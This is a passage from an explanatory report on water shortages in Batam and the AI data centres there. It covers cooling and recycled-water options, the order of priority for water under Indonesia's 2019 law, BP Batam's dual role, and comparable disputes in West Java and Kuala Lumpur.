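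In Johor, DayOne takes water from the Tebrau river and treats it at its own works, whose second phase opened in November 2026, according to Berita Harian's *Syarikat pusat data guna air Sungai Tebrau untuk penyejukan*. This eases the load on public treatment plants but still uses fresh river water. Batam could not do the same because it has no river large enough.

A Malaysian deputy minister told parliament that two suppliers provide Johor's data centres with up to 12 million litres of reclaimed water a day, according to Malaysiakini's *K'jaan tolak pelaburan pusat data jika jejaskan kecukupan bekalan air rakyat*. But Charles Santiago, a former head of the national water regulator, says most of the data centres' water still comes from rivers through ordinary treatment plants. Since September 2025, the regulator's guidelines have called for data centres to use reclaimed water where available,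 or else air-cooled systems that discharge no water.

Recycled water also has risks. In January 2026 a Meta data centre released a rare bacterium into the sewers of Cheyenne, Wyoming, when it flushed its water system. Nor Hisham Mohd Ghazali, a water engineer, told The Star that the same could happen in Malaysia without proper testing.

Batam has considered reusing its waste water for years. In 2020 BP Batam had almost finished a sewage treatment plant at Bengkong Sadai. Tribun Batam's *Wastewater Treatment Plant (IPAL) Becomes a Solution for Preserving Reservoir Water* (2020) presented the plant as a way to protect the reservoirs. BP Batam planned to reuse about 20 million litres a day, about two thirds of its projection for the nine Nongsa centres. But the 2026 announcements about water for data centres do not mention this plan. Using this water at the park would require a separate pipe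 and further treatment. It would leave more reservoir water for other customers, but Nongsa's homes would benefit only if BP Batam could get that water to them.

### Cooling with less water

Avoiding evaporative cooling takes about 47 kilowatt-hours of extra electricity for each cubic metre of water saved, more than ten times the electricity needed to desalinate the same amount. At Johor's lowest electricity price, the extra electricity costs nearly 5 dollars per cubic metre saved, compared with about 2 dollars for a cubic metre of desalinated water. A company with cooling towers would therefore have good reason to keep them and buy desalinated water.

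New AI sites may need neither evaporation nor desalination if their chips can run on warm cooling water. BP Batam could encourage this by limiting how many litres of water a site may use per kilowatt-hour, but the reports on its policy mention no such limit.

New buildings that use little water would prevent a future problem for Nongsa's homes but wouldn't fix the current one. Converting the park's existing buildings to use less water could free up perhaps 33 litres per second, but this would help the homes only if BP Batam sent that water to the villages.

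### A treatment plant, better pipes and new reservoirs

BP Batam planned a treatment plant for the Nongsa zone. If it drew on the reservoirs, it would allow more water to be taken from them without adding any to the island's supply. At its full output of 30 million litres a day, it would use about 11 million cubic metres a year, a fifth of what the treatment plants can draw from a full Duriangkang reservoir. Using reservoir water this way would defeat the purpose of the desalination policy. That policy may have replaced the plan for the plant, but BP Batam has not announced that it dropped the plan.

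Repairing pipes could help homes much sooner. If ABH stopped leaks equal to 1 per cent of the island's production, it would save about 42 litres per second, again close to what the Nongsa plant lost in September. Nobody has published the island's leakage rate, so it is hard to tell how easy this would be.

The pipe work that BP Batam described in March, including a then-unfinished pipeline between Sukajadi and Bukit Senyum, helps neighbourhoods other than Nongsa. The planned connection to Batu Besar is the project most likely to help Nongsa, but it had not solved the problem by the protest of 25 November. Ombudsman RI has urged BP Batam to fund the replacement of old pipes over several years, because one year's budget will not be enough.

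New reservoirs would take longer. Johor and the Malaysian government are spending 5 billion ringgit on three reservoirs and three treatment plants, according to The Star. Batam has less room, and its most obvious candidate is the reservoir at Baloi, which is polluted and heavily settled. Like dredging and cloud seeding, any new reservoir would also depend on rain, though the extra storage would help supplies last longer in a drought.

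### A limit on new projects

By late September 2026, BP Batam had not set the limit on data centres that Ariastuty had once expected, and was still negotiating over six more projects.

Elsewhere in Indonesia, the Singapore company BDx plans a 640-megawatt data centre complex near the Jatiluhur dam in West Java, a major source of Jakarta's drinking water. The complex would use 6 million litres of water a day at first, and more later. The governor, Dedi Mulyadi, attended the groundbreaking in July 2026 but halted the work about two months later because the project had no full environmental assessment, according to The Jakarta Post's *Data hubs' troubled waters* (2026). Lianhe Zaobao reports that the work is suspended until the company has the assessment and its permits, and that the province still welcomes data centres.

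National ministers have also become more cautious. Jawa Pos' *AHY Ingatkan Pembangunan Proyek Data Center Harus Perhitungkan Dampak Lingkungan* (2026) reports that in October the communications minister, Meutya Hafid, urged the authorities to consider energy and water together before issuing permits for AI data centres. In Batam, such a check would matter most for the six projects still under negotiation, because DayOne and others have already signed contracts and started building. Refusing those six would limit future demand on the reservoirs, but it would not restore Nongsa's water supply, because none of them is using water yet.

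## Who decides who gets water first, and what say do residents have?

Indonesian law puts people's daily water needs ahead of business. But in Batam, a single authority recruits data centres, supplies water to homes and largely decides who gets less water in a shortage. Residents can ask for information, complain and go to court, but none of these would have brought water quickly in October 2026.

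### The order of priority

The constitution puts water under state control and requires that it "be used to the greatest benefit of the people", in The Jakarta Post's translation (2019). A 2004 law nevertheless gave private companies wide rights to use it. The Constitutional Court at first accepted the law, provided its regulations met a series of conditions, according to Law for ASEAN, a Thai government website on the region's laws. In 2015, ruling on a new petition, the court struck down the whole law.

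Its replacement, Indonesia's 2019 water resources law, ranks the uses of water in this order:

1. people's daily needs
2. small-scale farming
3. businesses that meet daily needs through a drinking-water system
4. non-commercial uses in the public interest, such as religious activities
5. other businesses with a permit

If there is not enough water for the first three, daily needs come before everything else. The official explanation of the law sets the guaranteed minimum at 60 litres per person per day. Daily needs include water for worship, drinking, cooking, bathing, washing and toilets. Residents of Nongsa reported going short of water for most of these. The explanation lists machine cooling as an example of business use, which puts a data centre's cooling water in the last group.

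Private companies also come last for permits to use water. They can get one only if enough water remains after supplying people's daily needs and small farms. The Indonesian law firm AHP (2019) concluded that the law had removed any doubt about priorities.

The law has changed since then, most recently through a 2023 act, according to *Summary Analisis dan Evaluasi Pemantauan Pelaksanaan UU 17/2019* (2024) by parliament's research office, Badan Keahlian DPR RI. But the ranking seems to have survived. A 2024 government regulation uses a similar order for permits, according to a legal commentary on Mondaq.

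### Does the ranking apply to customers on a pipe?

AHP's conclusion is too confident for a case like Batam's. The law ranks those who take water from a source such as a reservoir. When a data centre buys tap water, the water operator is the one that takes it from the source. BP Batam could argue that the whole piped network belongs in third place, and that the law does not rank the customers within it.

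Residents could answer that the third priority covers only water for daily needs, which do not include cooling computers. Their reading fits the wording better, but only a court or a clearer regulation could settle the matter.

The two sides could also disagree about whether water was short. At 60 litres each, Batam's 1.3 million people need 78 million litres a day, about a fifth of the island's daily output in January 2026. BP Batam could argue that there was enough for both residents' minimum needs and business. But the law allows business use only once daily needs "have been met", and the daily needs of residents in Bakau Serip had not been met.

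Even the failing Nongsa plant probably produced enough water for the legal minimum until it closed. If its connections served 7,000 families of four, they needed about 19 litres per second to get 60 litres per person per day. The plant was still producing 40 litres per second in late September. Some of that leaked away or went to resorts and other businesses, and which homes got the rest depended on their height and the water pressure. To follow the legal order of priority, ABH would have had to restrict the businesses on the local network and give the highest houses fixed hours of supply.

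### Enforcing it in a shortage

The law lets the national and local governments decide how people use water in an emergency, so that the uses with the highest priority get it. The official explanation defines an emergency as an unforeseen hardship that needs an immediate response, and gives drought as its example. The power therefore seems to cover the 2026 shortage, although a lawyer might argue that the shortage was foreseen because BP Batam had warned of falling reservoirs since February. The accounts of the shortage do not mention anyone using this power.

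The water law requires the city government to meet residents' minimum daily needs and develop the local drinking-water system. If the city neglects these duties and public services suffer, a higher level of government must take over. These provisions support the argument made in 2020 by Yudi Kurnain, a provincial legislator, that authority over drinking water belongs to mayors and governors. But BP Batam's powers come from separate legislation on free trade zones, and it has accepted responsibility for the supply. The city and BP Batam could therefore each hold the other responsible, the city because BP Batam runs the water supply and BP Batam because the water law assigns these duties to the city.

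Under the 2019 law, permits to produce drinking water for daily needs go to state-owned, regional or village companies. But the private group Moya has a majority stake in both companies that run Batam's water system. This may be lawful if BP Batam holds the permit and the companies work as its contractors, but outsiders cannot check because the contracts are secret.

The law gives residents the right to obtain information about how the authorities manage water, seek compensation for losses that this management causes, file complaints and sue. UNEP, the United Nations environment agency, says the 2024 regulation also sets out how the authorities must follow up complaints, including with sanctions. None of the accounts of the protests mentions a lawsuit. A lawsuit would have been slow, and BP Batam and its operators hold the best evidence, such as meter readings.

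The criminal penalties do little to protect the ranking. Someone who deliberately uses water for business without a permit faces one to three years in prison and a fine of up to 5 billion rupiah. The 2019 text sets no penalty for an official who supplies a business before a home. Hermawan and Hananto (2022), in *Issues on Water Privatization Under New Regulation*, expected Indonesians to keep facing the same problems with private water companies, even though the law now ranks private use last.

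### Who approves what

| Body | What it decides or runs | Its part in the Nongsa dispute |
|---|---|---|
| BP Batam | investment approvals, land, reservoirs and the water service | approved DayOne's expansion, promised residents water and tankers |
| City government | residents' minimum water needs, under the 2019 law | its mayor also heads BP Batam |
| Economic affairs ministry | regulates Nongsa Digital Park | did not answer AFP's questions |
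| The park's manager | the site and its tenants | says household supply is outside its authority |
| ABH and Air Batam Hulu | the pipes, and the treatment plants and reservoirs | rationed the supply |

The ministry's role comes from AFP's report in The Straits Times. It is probably smaller at Kabil, which is outside the special economic zone.

This division of work makes it hard for a resident with a dry tap to know whom to ask. The park's manager does not supply homes, ABH can say that it only distributes what the treatment plants produce, and the ministry is in Jakarta. BP Batam is ultimately responsible for most of the decisions that affect both homes and data centres.

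### One authority with two jobs

Amsakar Achmad is responsible for residents as mayor and for attracting investors as head of BP Batam. When he said in October that data centres had not caused the cuts, he was defending an industry that BP Batam had recruited. He may well have been right about the main cause, but residents had little reason to take his word for it because BP Batam had not published the records that could prove it.

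Lower-ranking officials have the same overlapping roles. Denny Tondano, who explained the shortage to the press in September, had moved from the water task force to commercial affairs. When water is short, officials in this position have to choose between customers they serve and companies they are trying to attract. Investors who lose their supply can go elsewhere more easily than households in Bakau Serip, for example by taking their next project to Johor.

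There is also a good case for keeping the jobs together. An authority that controls both investment and water can refuse a project until the company finds its own supply, as BP Batam did when it made DayOne's expansion conditional on a desalination plant. A separate water company would have to ask the investment office to impose such a condition. One authority can also plan pipes and industrial sites together, and spend income from investors on the network. And because the elected mayor also runs the authority, voters know whom to blame, whereas two separate officials could blame each other.

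The arrangement depends on someone outside BP Batam being able to check how it uses its power. The ombudsman's provincial office has done the most of this checking, through surveys, inspections and public criticism, but it could not get the operating contracts. One member of the city council criticised the pipes in Tanjung Uncang in 2024. Accounts of the 2026 protests mention no inquiry by the council or the national parliament, although either could have raised the matter without press coverage.

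Splitting BP Batam would be slow and might not help if the new water authority also lacked money. Publishing the contracts, meter readings and a fixed order for rationing would be quicker. Residents could then see whether BP Batam was favouring investors, even if it kept both jobs.

### What an environmental review would cover

A large development in Indonesia needs an environmental impact assessment (AMDAL) and a building approval (PBG). The developer must have the AMDAL before going ahead, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore's BDx AI sticks to 2027 target after Indonesia halts work*. People directly affected by the project should have a chance to comment while the developer prepares the AMDAL. Smaller projects can usually submit a simpler plan.

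The rules can be lighter inside a planned estate. If the developer already has an environmental impact assessment (AMDAL) for the whole site, a company building there can generally submit a detailed environmental management plan instead of a new assessment. This avoids repeating the same study for every building, but neighbours may have had their chance to comment years before anyone knew how much water AI computing would need. It is unclear whether this happened in Nongsa, or how much cooling water any assessment there was based on.

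It is also unclear which assessments for Batam's data centres the public can read. Under the 2019 law, the government must give interested parties access to its water information system, but the law does not specifically require companies to publish their water use. Such figures would have helped in October, when the authorities dismissed the protesters' complaints partly on the grounds that the data centres were not yet operating, according to an editorial in The Jakarta Post. By BP Batam's own count, two of the data centres were already operating.

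### West Java's missing permits

Missing permits can halt a data centre project, as happened to BDx near the Jatiluhur dam in West Java. Governor Dedi Mulyadi inspected the site on 28 September and ordered work to stop two days later because the company had neither its AMDAL nor its building approval. He said he had raised the matter on 28 July, the day he attended the groundbreaking ceremony. He insists in The Jakarta Post's *Govt suspends BDx data center project in West Java amid environmental concern* (2026) that the project had not broken environmental rules and that only the permits were missing.

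The Jakarta Post's *Deciphering Indonesia's data center dilemma* (2026) attributes the halt mainly to local pressure for a review of the project's water use. West Java's authorities say the finished site could need 384 litres per second, or about 33 million litres a day. For 640 megawatts of computers, that is about 2.2 litres per kilowatt-hour, the same as Singapore's median, so the plans probably include evaporative cooling. Officials say the local allocation is large enough. Dedi asked a University of Indonesia academic for an independent assessment and asked for the environmental analysis to be made public, which suggests that publication is not automatic.

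The local government of Purwakarta was responsible for the permits, and the province for supervision. The governor could therefore stop work without reversing his own permit decision. BP Batam, by contrast, would have to stop a project it had approved itself.

The halt gave residents time, and perhaps a public assessment, but it did not settle how much water the site will use. Dedi also wanted officials to speed up the permits, as The Jakarta Post's *Water concerns triggers suspension of West Java data center project* (2026) reports, and BDx still expected to open the first part in early 2027.

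The national Industry Ministry objected even to the delay. Its deputy minister, Faisol Riza, accepted that some permits were missing but said BDx had already invested through the national investment ministry. He blamed poor coordination between central and regional governments, according to The Jakarta Post's *Data center project should not be halted amid policy rift* (2026).

### Kota Damansara's objection period

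Residents of Kota Damansara, a suburb of Kuala Lumpur, could object to a three-storey data centre before anyone had approved it. Planning rules required the developer to put up a notice at the site. Residents found wrong reference numbers and contact details on the notice, so the Petaling Jaya city council ordered a new one and extended the objection period from 15 to 27 July 2026. The council had received about 290 objections by 21 July, according to Lowyat.NET's *Proposed Kota Damansara Data Centre Sparks Opposition From Residents*.

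The council also wrote to 11 homeowners within 20 metres of the site and promised a briefing for everyone who had responded. Guidelines from 2024 require at least 50 metres between a data centre and neighbouring homes. A coalition representing more than 500 households complained that the original period had lasted seven days instead of the 21 it said the law provided.

More than 9,000 people signed a petition against the project. Their member of parliament, Ramanan Ramakrishnan, and a city councillor both filed formal objections and asked for the technical reports to be published. Ramanan was also a government minister, which gave residents an advantage that few neighbourhoods have.

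The developer's consultant then withdrew the application to reconsider whether the site was suitable. The Star's *Controversial Kota Damansara data centre proposal withdrawn* (2026) reported this on 30 July, so the August date in AFP's report is probably wrong. On 20 August Malaysiakini's *Ramanan* (2026) described the project as on hold. The council never ruled on the objections, so we can't know whether they would have succeeded, and the developer could apply again.

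Public pressure also won Nongsa residents water tankers and a promise to restore their supply. The Jakarta Post and Lianhe Zaobao both present the desalination policy as a response to their anger. But there is no sign that residents had a site notice, a deadline for objections or the promise of a briefing. The data centres they were protesting about were also already running, so it was too late to object to the plans. Residents have a better chance to object to the six projects that BP Batam is still negotiating, if it tells them about the projects in time.

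### Utility first, investment follows

Suyono Saputra, the Batam economist, summed up his proposal in The Jakarta Post as "utility first, investment follows". Taken literally, this means BP Batam should have the water and electricity ready before it lets a data centre open. In Berita Harian he is milder, saying that infrastructure must grow along with investment. The AI campus at Kabil is due to start opening before its desalination plant is ready, so the strict version would delay it, while the milder one might not.

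Siwage Dharma Negara, who helps run the Indonesia programme at Singapore's ISEAS–Yusof Ishak Institute, wants more water storage, better pipes and clear environmental standards. BP Batam has struggled to pay for pipes, but standards would cost it little. The Jakarta Post's article on Indonesia's "dilemma" proposes that the government check local water and infrastructure before deciding where data centres can go. More than 60 per cent of the country's data centres are in Greater Jakarta and Batam. Johor has already stopped approving the most water-intensive projects.

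Local campaigners mostly ask for balance rather than a ban. Gari Dafit Semet, the mangrove guide from Bakau Serip, says he does not oppose development but wants the government to protect the environment as industry grows. Hotmauli Sidabalok of the water foundation Yayasan Amerta Air Indonesia warns of "environmental injustice" if homes have to compete with data centres for water, according to Global Voices. Agus Hasan, the professor in Norway, wants full access to the water figures. HuffPost Greece reports that he told the BBC people will react if they are not kept informed while their taps run dry, and that they will be right to.

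Officials agree with part of this. Amsakar says he wants investment to grow but must consider the infrastructure it needs, Lianhe Zaobao reports. ABH's spokesman, Ginda Alamsyah, told AFP that the company supports policies to attract investors but that the authorities must manage water demand properly.

The data-centre industry says it does not object to strict rules if they are predictable. After the West Java halt, Hendra Suryakusuma, who heads the industry association, asked for "clear and firm rules" on what a project needs, who decides and how long it takes. The Jakarta Post's *Data center firms push for clearer, coordinated approvals* (2026) reports that his association wants governments, water suppliers, the electricity company and investors to settle the requirements before major construction starts.

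This is close to Suyono's proposal, although the association also wants officials to process permits in parallel to save time. As reported, its plan does not include publishing each site's water use or giving neighbours a formal say. BP Batam could do both for the six projects under negotiation by announcing how much water each would need and where it would come from, and by inviting objections before it decides.
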